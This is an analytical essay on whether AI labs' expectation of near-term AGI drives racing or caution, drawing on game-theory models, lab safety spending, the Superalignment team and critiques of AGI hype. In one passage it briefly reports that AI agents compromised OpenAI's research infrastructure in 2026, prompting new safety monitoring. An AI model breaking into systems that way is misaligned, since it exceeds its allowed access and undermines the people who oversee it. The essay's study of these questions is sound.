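The calculation assumes that each lab can see what the other did before it chooses again, that neither cuts corners by mistake, and that the payoffs stay the same from round to round. It also assumes that the end of the contest has no consequences of its own. If cutting corners in the last round could kill everyone, a payoff of 1 is far too high. If the payoff for cutting corners were low enough, the labs would be in what economists call an assurance game, where each prefers to be careful as long as the other is.

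### How talk of a race can start one

Unlike the labs in the game above, real labs have to guess what sort of rival they face, partly from what people say. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that the talk reflected some real changes, such as companies' competition for a small pool of researchers, but looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

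A small addition to the repeated game shows how talk could have this effect. Suppose a lab's rival is one of two types: it either stays careful for as long as the lab does, or it always cuts corners. If $\delta$ is 0.8, so that the lab expects five rounds, it should start out careful even if there is only a one in seven chance that its rival is the careful type. If $\delta$ falls to 0.6, so that the lab expects two and a half rounds, the chance has to be at least one in two. A lab that believes AGI is near therefore needs more trust in its rival to start out careful, and speeches about a ruthless competitor reduce that trust.

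Fudenberg and Koh find something similar in a more general model, in which each firm wants to stop if its rival does, but suspects that the rival may be a "crazy type" that never will. With little trust, the firms always race until there is a disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to the end, and with high trust, an endless race between two rational firms becomes very unlikely.

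Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. After five rounds, each further round had a one in five chance of being the last. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and they also tended to choose it more when they fell behind. Their general attitude to risk made no significant difference.

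These patterns are suggestive, but Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them only after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. The setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt careful labs too. Fear of a shared disaster might lead people to take fewer risks than they did in the experiment.

### The argument that China will not stop

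Many people in the industry say that a pause would hand the lead to China, even if the American labs came to trust one another. Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay he proposed that allied countries scale up quickly while restricting rivals' access to advanced chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the same year that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy infrastructure. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces these arguments back to 2017. According to the New Yorker, Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI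 needed billions in government funding to keep up, but one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

People can want to beat China without expecting AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz using the race to argue against European-style regulation. Much of the talk about China would probably continue even if every lab changed its AGI forecast to 2060.

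The evidence that the Chinese government is racing towards AGI is thin. Transformer notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. The country's latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh has since concluded that US-associated actors built and promoted almost all of the story of a race with China for superintelligence. The same work warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

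This undermines the claim that China's government is racing, but Chinese companies might continue even if American ones stopped. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and a company can overtake a paused competitor without aiming at AGI. How much this should worry an American lab depends on its lead. A lab that is a year ahead of the nearest Chinese company would keep most of that lead after a three-month pause.

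For most decisions inside a lab, competition from nearby labs matters more than competition from China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the existing race to AGI as mainly between companies headquartered in the United States.

### Jacob Coxon's charge

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at two of those companies, OpenAI and then Anthropic, said the same in public. He resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not properly absorbed what was at stake. He said that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would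 be as responsible as they were.

A lab that thinks it is the most careful has a moral reason to win the race, and its concern about the danger becomes a reason to hurry. This is troubling because every lab can think the same of itself.

Two senior colleagues backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that people there believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Of these two causes, only the fear of competitors getting there first depends on expecting something like AGI.

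Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain there from exaggerating how powerful its technology is, although he still held equity in OpenAI. But in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to skip steps. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on.

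So his testimony is good evidence that researchers at Anthropic think they are in a race, but weak evidence that the race had already led the company to drop safety work. He had been there only four months and may have missed something. Taken at face value, his account fits a lab that keeps up its precautions but builds faster than it thinks wise.

### Is there a winner-take-all prize?

Being first is often worth less than people expect. Askell and colleagues argue that a follower can build on the leader's research, knows more about the market and the rules, and may find it easier to adapt. They also think the race may never end, in which case a lab that falls behind can still take the lead later.

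The incentive to race depends heavily on whether self-improving AI would widen a lab's lead. In Shah and colleagues' growth model, if $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1, the lab with better software also improves faster, so a small lead becomes a large one. If the ratio is below 1, the follower improves faster in percentage terms and closes the gap. Estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of 1, so a decisive advantage is possible but far from established.

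Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the race between labs is due to the prize for winning. In Gan's scenario, three labs take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If a common rule set the pace that best served the labs' joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. The labs go faster without the rule because they compete with each other and because each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Removing competition first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk. Competition's share is 65% when averaged over the two orders in which these causes can be removed.

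These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate real risks. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from someone else's example, then chose a desire to win that would make the labs move that fast. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share drops to 44%. Gan's result also doesn't depend on AGI bringing world domination, because the prize in the model is commercial leadership.

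Labs may race to build AGI even when they expect it to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that all firms keep going in this situation if there are more than a certain number of them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win. This would explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it.

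Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, risk appears once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, and if it is high enough, racing flat out is no longer an equilibrium. Their results differ from those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues partly because firms in the latter's model commit once and for all, while Fudenberg and Koh's can watch each other and change speed at any moment.

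### Do labs know where their rivals stand?

Labs can see only part of their competitors' progress. Anyone can test a released model, but companies keep their most capable systems internal for months before release. Nolan reports that OpenAI told reporters on September 8, 2026, that it had begun training on August 28 a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Competitors may have heard rumours, but the public learned of the training eleven days after it began, and only because OpenAI chose to announce it.

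Later models differ most clearly from *Racing to the Precipice* on whether this secrecy is dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge of rivals makes things worse. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) traces that result to an extreme assumption, that the team with even a tiny lead is certain to win. When luck also affects who wins, labs that discover they are close together still cut corners, but labs that discover they are far apart feel less pressure to do so. If small leads don't settle the race, the second effect is usually larger, so openness about capabilities usually makes the race safer.

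Openness also helps when labs can respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking a mutual slowdown more tempting. These later assumptions seem closer to reality, where labs release models every few months and nobody knows which approach will work best. A lab that can't see its rivals' unreleased systems has to plan for the worst case, which looks worse the sooner the lab expects AGI.

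### Does safety work always slow a lab down?

Some safety work improves the product. A model that reliably does what its users intend is easier to sell, and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have used this to argue that safety and capability don't inherently conflict. They say their more powerful models also follow users' intentions better most of the time. But when such a model does go wrong, the consequences can be more severe, and looking for rare failures takes time without making the model more useful for everyday tasks.

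*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can even slow firms down, because they may delay releasing an AI system to learn from a rival's experience with its own. But this applies to releases, and a lab waiting to release one model can keep training the next.

Drug companies also gain a lot from reaching the market early, but they don't compete to skip their trials. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulators, courts and customers, who make unsafe products expensive. These pressures are weaker for AI companies, because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and many of the people it might harm never bought it.

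These pressures also take time to work, because customers have to notice the harm before they leave and a court has to hear the case. Askell and colleagues point out that if progress came in a sudden leap, markets and liability law might do little to encourage safe development. A company that expects AGI in two years has little reason to fear a lawsuit that would take five years.

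## The case that expecting AGI soon makes labs cautious

People who think short timelines make labs cautious credit the expectation of AGI for the labs' safety work. The frontier labs test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and they hire people to work out how to control a machine smarter than humans. They started doing both before their models could do much harm. A company that expected its chatbot never to do more than write emails and code would have no reason to do either. On this view, labs run by people who thought AGI was a fantasy would still have competed for customers, but they would have had no alignment teams, tests for dangerous capabilities or safety frameworks.

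Some lab leaders' histories fit this account. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, six years before ChatGPT, as he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Pachocki describes a night in mid-2023 when an experiment convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. They stayed at the office wondering how to alert people. But they went on building the machines, so the belief that worried them also gave them a reason to continue.

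A survey from the same year weakly supports this view. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 51 experts how far they agreed that labs should adopt each of 50 safety practices, on a scale from -2 to 2. Agreement averaged 1.54 among lab employees, 1.36 among people in civil society and 1.16 among academics. But the researchers had picked people who knew about AGI safety and governance, so the lab employees were not typical of their companies. The researchers also drew many of the practices from what labs were already doing or planning. Across all respondents, two of the least popular practices were notifying other labs (0.4) and avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6), either of which could make a lab lose its lead.

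### When winning recklessly is worse than waiting

Add to the prisoner's dilemma the belief that cutting corners could cause a disaster that ruins the winner too. Keep the earlier payoffs, and suppose there is a 50% chance of a disaster, worth 0 to everyone, if either lab cuts corners or both do. Lab A's expected payoff comes first:

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
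| Lab A cuts corners | 2.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Cutting corners against a careful rival used to yield 5. It now yields 2.5, less than the 3 that each lab gets if both are careful. Each lab therefore does best by being careful if the other lab is careful too. If the other lab cuts corners, doing the same is still slightly better. This is an assurance game, and the labs can get stuck with both being careful or both cutting corners, depending on what they expect of each other.

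Two beliefs turn the prisoner's dilemma into this game: that a disaster is likely enough, and that it would be bad enough. Let $p$ be the chance of disaster if one lab cuts corners, and let a disaster be worth $-d$ to every lab. Cutting corners against a careful rival stops paying when

$$5(1-p) - pd < 3, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{2}{5+d}$$

If a disaster is no worse than losing the race ($d = 0$), the risk that one lab adds by cutting corners ($p$) has to exceed 40%. If a disaster is far worse ($d = 20$), $p$ only has to exceed 8%. Nobody has measured $p$. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is for the risk from AI as a whole, so it can't be compared with these thresholds.

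Whether a lab would hold back alone depends on a third belief, about how much its own recklessness adds to the danger when a rival is already reckless. In the table it adds nothing, so a lab can't make itself safer by being careful while its rival is reckless. Suppose instead that $d$ is 20 and that the chance of disaster is 10% with one reckless lab and 20% with two. Against a reckless rival, being careful is worth -2 and cutting corners -3.2. A lab that believed this would be careful whatever anyone else did. Anthropic's view is closer to the opposite. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead.

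The assurance game also weakens the argument that short timelines make restraint impossible. In this game, a lab can have reason to be careful even in the last round, when it no longer fears retaliation, because its own recklessness could ruin it. But with the payoffs in the table, it should be careful only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its rival will be too. If the chance of disaster rises to 80%, a one-in-eleven chance is enough, so a lab that has more to fear from disaster needs less trust in its rival.

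Direct contact between labs could increase trust. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that by mid-September the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks.

Some of what labs say fits the assurance game. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the company's share prospectus that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma could also offer to slow down if its rivals did, knowing that it would cheat once they had. Telling the two apart would require seeing what the lab did after its rivals agreed.

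### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can reward caution directly. His "race to the top" is competition in which labs copy one another's safety practices, and he stresses that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When a researcher joins Anthropic because of a practice it has adopted, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people do this, he writes, other companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

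This kind of reward can make caution the better choice for a lab whatever its rival does. If a good reputation is worth 1 extra point to a careful lab, then in the table above the lab gets 1 instead of 0 against a reckless rival, more than the 0.5 it would get by being reckless too. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the reward would have to be worth more than 2 points to have the same effect. So the race to the top works best among labs that already fear a disaster.

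The expectation of AGI probably strengthens it too, because researchers who expect AGI soon have more reason to care how a prospective employer plans to handle it.

Amodei admits that the strategy involves "a real tension", because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still influence others.

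Amodei has a stake in the argument, and his main evidence is what he has seen while recruiting. A critic's concession is more convincing. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The best independent evidence is the spread of frontier safety frameworks. Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had adopted one after Anthropic by March 2026, many of which had modelled theirs on Anthropic's. The race to the top may not be the only cause, because the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and companies that adopted one later may have been preparing for regulation.

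Companies can also copy each other in weakening safety policies. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that others would use this as an excuse to weaken theirs.

A more recent case is just as hard to interpret. In autumn 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to that of its own staff. OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside organisations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, but by then the White House had also urged the industry to take similar steps.

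### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. According to a copy of OpenAI's reasoning on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policy documents, superintelligence "could arrive within the decade", and solving the technical problems of controlling it was among the most important tasks of the time. OpenAI was acting on that timeline before the danger existed, and it promised the team substantial resources, so if expecting AGI makes labs cautious, the effect should be visible in this case.

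OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". That is less than it sounds, because OpenAI was growing quickly and the promise covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If its total had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been only 2.5% of the total by July 2026. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team also never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year.

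OpenAI gave the team far less than 20% on any of these readings, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team received its computing power through the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team's share was around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

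Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there, led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He also thought OpenAI was overdue in getting "incredibly serious about the implications of AGI", as Fortune (2024) reported. At least six other safety researchers had left in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

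Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to keep "elevating" its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to emphasize testing models under development more, and theoretical ways to control future ones less. OpenAI later said it was still keeping the 20% commitment, which it interpreted as covering safety work beyond the Superalignment team. The original announcement, however, had introduced the team and the computing power together.

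Office politics may explain part of what happened. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and he stopped taking part in the team's work after Altman returned. Five sources said the shortage then worsened because the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had faced the same problems from the start.

Lawfare considers two things outsiders could infer from the departures. If the researchers sincerely thought AI could be deadly, they were giving up perhaps their best chance to do something about it, which suggests they had concluded that OpenAI would no longer support the work. Alternatively, OpenAI might have discovered that it could never build anything so dangerous, which would make closing the team an ordinary business decision. OpenAI later set a date for an automated AI researcher, which counts against the second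 explanation.

OpenAI's leaders seem to have dropped the team while still expecting AGI soon. That expectation led them to create the team and attracted talented people to it, but it didn't protect the team's budget from other uses of the same chips. In terms of the promise-requirement cycle, the promised 20% never became a requirement because nobody defined how to measure it.

### How much labs give to safety now

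Reliable figures on how many lab staff work on safety are scarce. *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an article on the anonymous site Intelligibberish, reports that OpenAI disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees at the time. The team's size is weak evidence of the share of OpenAI staff who work on safety, since the team's job was to keep the company's work true to its mission, and OpenAI has other people working on technical safety.

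In the week of July 13–20, 2026, safety work used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. To give a rough sense of scale, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing power for research and development at $4.1 billion, and 6% of that would be about $250 million.

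Anthropic published this measure partly because computing power is among the easiest inputs to verify, as Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The data covers only one week at one company. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic also cautions that the percentage doesn't measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if labs coordinated on slowing down.

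Publication counts give a longer but cruder record. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title. The share devoted to safety had been rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. If expecting AGI soon made a lab devote more of its effort to safety, Anthropic's share should have risen. But the count gives a product announcement the same weight as a year's research, and Anthropic now has many more products to write about. Labs also leave much of their work on frontier models unpublished.

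In August 2026, weeks after AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to the computing power it needed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure isn't comparable with the 20% OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023, which was a share of a fixed stock of computing power and was meant for research. OpenAI is also much richer now. Even so, the company accepted a large increase in its computing needs soon after a break-in, whereas three years earlier the prospect of superintelligence within a decade had not got the Superalignment team the chips it was promised.

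A lab can do more safety research without delaying AGI if it takes the computing power from its customers by offering them less capacity. Gan (2026) models that choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In the main scenario, taking computing power from customers, with more taken early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without changing when new capabilities arrive. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point. The starting chances are assumptions, as in Gan's model of the race.

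If Gan is roughly right, fear of losing the race to AGI was not a sufficient reason to refuse the Superalignment team computing power, because OpenAI could have used a little less to serve its customers. That fits Leike's complaint, which was about products. But product revenue also pays for the next model's chips, so a lab worried about its rivals may be reluctant to give up either the revenue or the chips.

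### Which dangers get attention

The expectation of AGI could also direct safety work towards some dangers and away from others. Most present harms will look small to someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within ten years. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems. It does not cover harm to a teenager after months of talking to a chatbot.

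Labs haven't ignored present harms, at least in public. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Safety* news page covered new protections for teenagers and an update on preventing violence, alongside a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. The page doesn't show how many people do each kind of work, so attention to catastrophe may still be drawing resources away from present harms. But parents, courts and regulators would press a company to protect teenagers even if nobody expected AGI. Without that expectation, it is much harder to see who would have pressed for research on controlling superintelligence in 2023.

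There is more evidence that labs favour safety work that also improves their products. Superalignment's research was about systems that did not exist yet, so it offered customers little. When OpenAI closed the team, Altman and Brockman called for "harmony of safety and capabilities". Altman has since said, according to Tech Brew, that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The company's safety page also lists a cybersecurity product, GPT-6 Cyber.

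Safety research that also advances capabilities can still make AI safer, and a lab under commercial pressure is more likely to keep funding it. But it can also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Gan finds that a lab loses little by committing a fixed share of its computing power to safety before it knows how well the research will work, unless that research also advances capabilities.

OpenAI says it is pursuing an automated AI researcher partly because such a system could also work on alignment. If it can, short timelines give OpenAI a safety reason to build the system quickly. But the company would then be relying on a very capable AI to help solve alignment before anyone had solved it for that AI.

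## The case that the expectation mainly secures money and authority

Critics who think the expectation of AGI mainly brings in money and authority would read the Superalignment episode differently. When OpenAI announced the team, it told the public that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and that the company was preparing for it. These critics would say that message helped OpenAI whether or not the team received the chips it was promised.

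On this view, talk of imminent AGI attracts investors, who want a share of what could be the most valuable technology ever made. It also makes the labs look like the only competent guardians, because hardly anyone else has worked with such systems. Warnings that AGI could end civilisation help too, because they imply that it would be very powerful and that someone responsible should control it. The labs then favour safety measures that make them look responsible and avoid any that would slow their growth.

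The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people aren't set up to solve climate change anyway. By his reasoning, the world should build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. Unlike earlier technological fixes, AGI comes with no account of how it would work.

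The institute thinks warnings of human extinction often have the same effect as promises, because they portray flawed systems as all-powerful. It points to OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, which described the possible benefits and damage of human-level AI as equally hard to imagine. But OpenAI was then a non-profit with nothing to sell, so although it needed donors and recruits, commercial motives can't fully explain that language.

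Others object to the idea's effect on policy. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, complain that such a fuzzy concept has an outsized influence on government. Mueller (2025) calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance" in the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence*, an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy. In a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, 77% would rather design AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue AGI directly.

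### Two essays about the future

Barkett gives the most detailed account of how talk about AGI could create authority, using two ideas from the social study of science. The first is the sociotechnical imaginary, a publicly performed, institutionally backed vision of a desirable future to be reached through technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea to compare countries such as the United States and South Korea, whose governments attached different national visions to nuclear power. Once enough people share an imaginary, they stop seeing it as one possible future among several. The second is the vanguard vision, a picture of the future put forward by the people closest to a technology, who claim the authority to say what it will mean for everyone else.

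Barkett compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about 1,000 words, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, of about 10,000. Neither announced a product or a technical result. A close reading found the same four rhetorical moves in both:

- Self-exemption: the writer distances himself from hype and then makes enormous claims. Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to foresee a doubled human lifespan and the defeat of most diseases.
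- Teleological naturalization: AGI appears as the next stage of history, and not as the result of particular companies' decisions. Altman runs from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age".
- Qualified acknowledgment: the writer admits a risk, but the admission doesn't change the forecast. Altman concedes that AI will change jobs, then remarks that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
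- Implicit indispensability: the future in the essay depends on companies like the author's, though neither essay mentions investors, revenue or competitors. The word "we" slides between humanity and the company.

Altman and Amodei run rival companies and have different attitudes to risk, yet they tell the same story, so Barkett concludes that something about their position pushes them towards it. Barkett accepts the simpler explanation, that both know what investors and regulators like to hear, but thinks it is incomplete. By writing their essays, the chief executives also help to create the role of steward of humanity's technological future, which they then appear to fill naturally. Stricter disclosure rules might be enough to correct the essays if they were only marketing, but Barkett argues that if they create authority, the public needs forums in which labs have to appear as businesses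 with their own interests.

Barkett acknowledges that the study covers only two documents and leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It also has no evidence on how readers responded, so it can show an attempt to win authority but not whether the attempt worked. The choice of essays probably matters too, because both are about the benefits of AI and so naturally treat the risks as secondary. Amodei wrote that he had previously avoided discussing the benefits, partly so as not to sound like a propagandist.

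Any essay might also fail the test, because a lab leader who leaves out the risks can be accused of hype, and one who includes them can be accused of making a qualified acknowledgment. Barkett addresses this by checking whether the acknowledgment narrows the claims that follow, and finds that in Amodei's essay it doesn't. This check is reasonable, but it depends on one reader's judgment.

### Following the money

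The financial side of the argument is easier to check. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI "deep hype" because its promises are too far off to verify, and links it to venture capital, which funds young companies that may grow enormously. Venture capitalists expect most of their return to come from a future market, so a vague promise that the market will be gigantic is useful to them.

Several large deals were explicitly linked to AGI. Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023 was partly meant to help OpenAI build AGI. When Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, was launched at the White House in January 2025, the head of the Japanese investment firm SoftBank said that AGI was "coming very, very soon". Three months later SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, at a valuation of $300 billion. Belsunces Gonçalves calls it the largest round a private technology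 start-up had ever raised and says its explicit purpose was AGI research.

These investors were also buying into ChatGPT, which had millions of users, so the size of a funding round doesn't show how much of the money was invested because of the promise of AGI. The products have since become much more important. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, and Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year in September.

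According to Mowshowitz's reading of the share prospectus Anthropic published in October, the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. It therefore has little need to promote the prospect of AGI to cover this year's expenses.

But Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Its cash would cover about a sixth of that, and covering all of it would take more than twelve years of revenue at September's rate. These contracts make sense only if revenue grows several times over, so a promise about the future has become a financial obligation, much as in the promise-requirement cycle. Mowshowitz reports that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it.

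### What investors' expectations constrain

Investors have little reason to object to most safety measures, because they cost far less than slowing down. If Anthropic gave desks to ten outside evaluators and paid each of them $400,000 a year, about what it offers some junior staff, it would spend $4 million. Suppose instead that it expects its $65 billion revenue rate to double within a year, and a pause holds that rate flat for three months before growth resumes. It would lose about $14 billion in sales over the year. The doubling is an assumption, but even if revenue grew by 10% a year, the pause would cost about $1.4 billion, hundreds of times as much as the evaluators.

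If money governs labs' safety choices, we would expect them to readily allow testing, safety publications and visiting experts but be very reluctant to slow down. Anthropic's conduct fits this, since it has agreed to host evaluators but, by Mowshowitz's account, will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. However, a lab that sincerely feared a less careful rival would make the same choice.

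Outside shareholders will not be able to vote Anthropic's founders out. The founders hold a special class of share and, together with employees, can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that will run the company once enough founders have left. Shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price would cut the value of employees' stock and make it harder to raise money. An executive who wanted to slow down might therefore meet more resistance from colleagues than from investors.

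Altman has acknowledged the pressure that shareholders create. In September 2026 he ruled out taking OpenAI public that year. He said going public would be "ill-advised" given everything happening with safety, and that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He told Fortune that he was happy to do the safety work as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

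OpenAI had reasons to wait besides safety. The New York Times had reported in June that the company was leaning towards a delay, and that a top consideration was the listing of Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. War with Iran was also unsettling the markets. The safety explanation came when the delay was already likely, so it is weak evidence that the lab gave up money for safety.

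A private company has more freedom to slow down, but staying private also has a drawback for safety, because the company doesn't have to publish a prospectus. Anthropic disclosed its computing commitments, and who can overrule its trust, because it wanted to sell shares. A prospectus is also close to the kind of document Barkett asks for, in which a lab has to present itself as a business.

### The charge of regulatory capture

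Regulatory capture happens when companies shape their own regulation to benefit themselves. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that talk of an AGI arms race makes this easier by presenting the labs as strategic assets whose advice governments need. In May 2023, Altman warned a US Senate hearing about the dangers of AGI. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another witness, told the senators that AGI was not that close "despite all of the media hype". If Marcus was right, the senators had less reason to defer to the companies trying to build AGI.

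A rule can favour large companies even if it treats every company alike. Compulsory testing that costs $20 million a year would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in sales. A law that covered only the biggest developers would avoid this problem, so one way to check a lab's motives is to see whether it supports exempting smaller developers.

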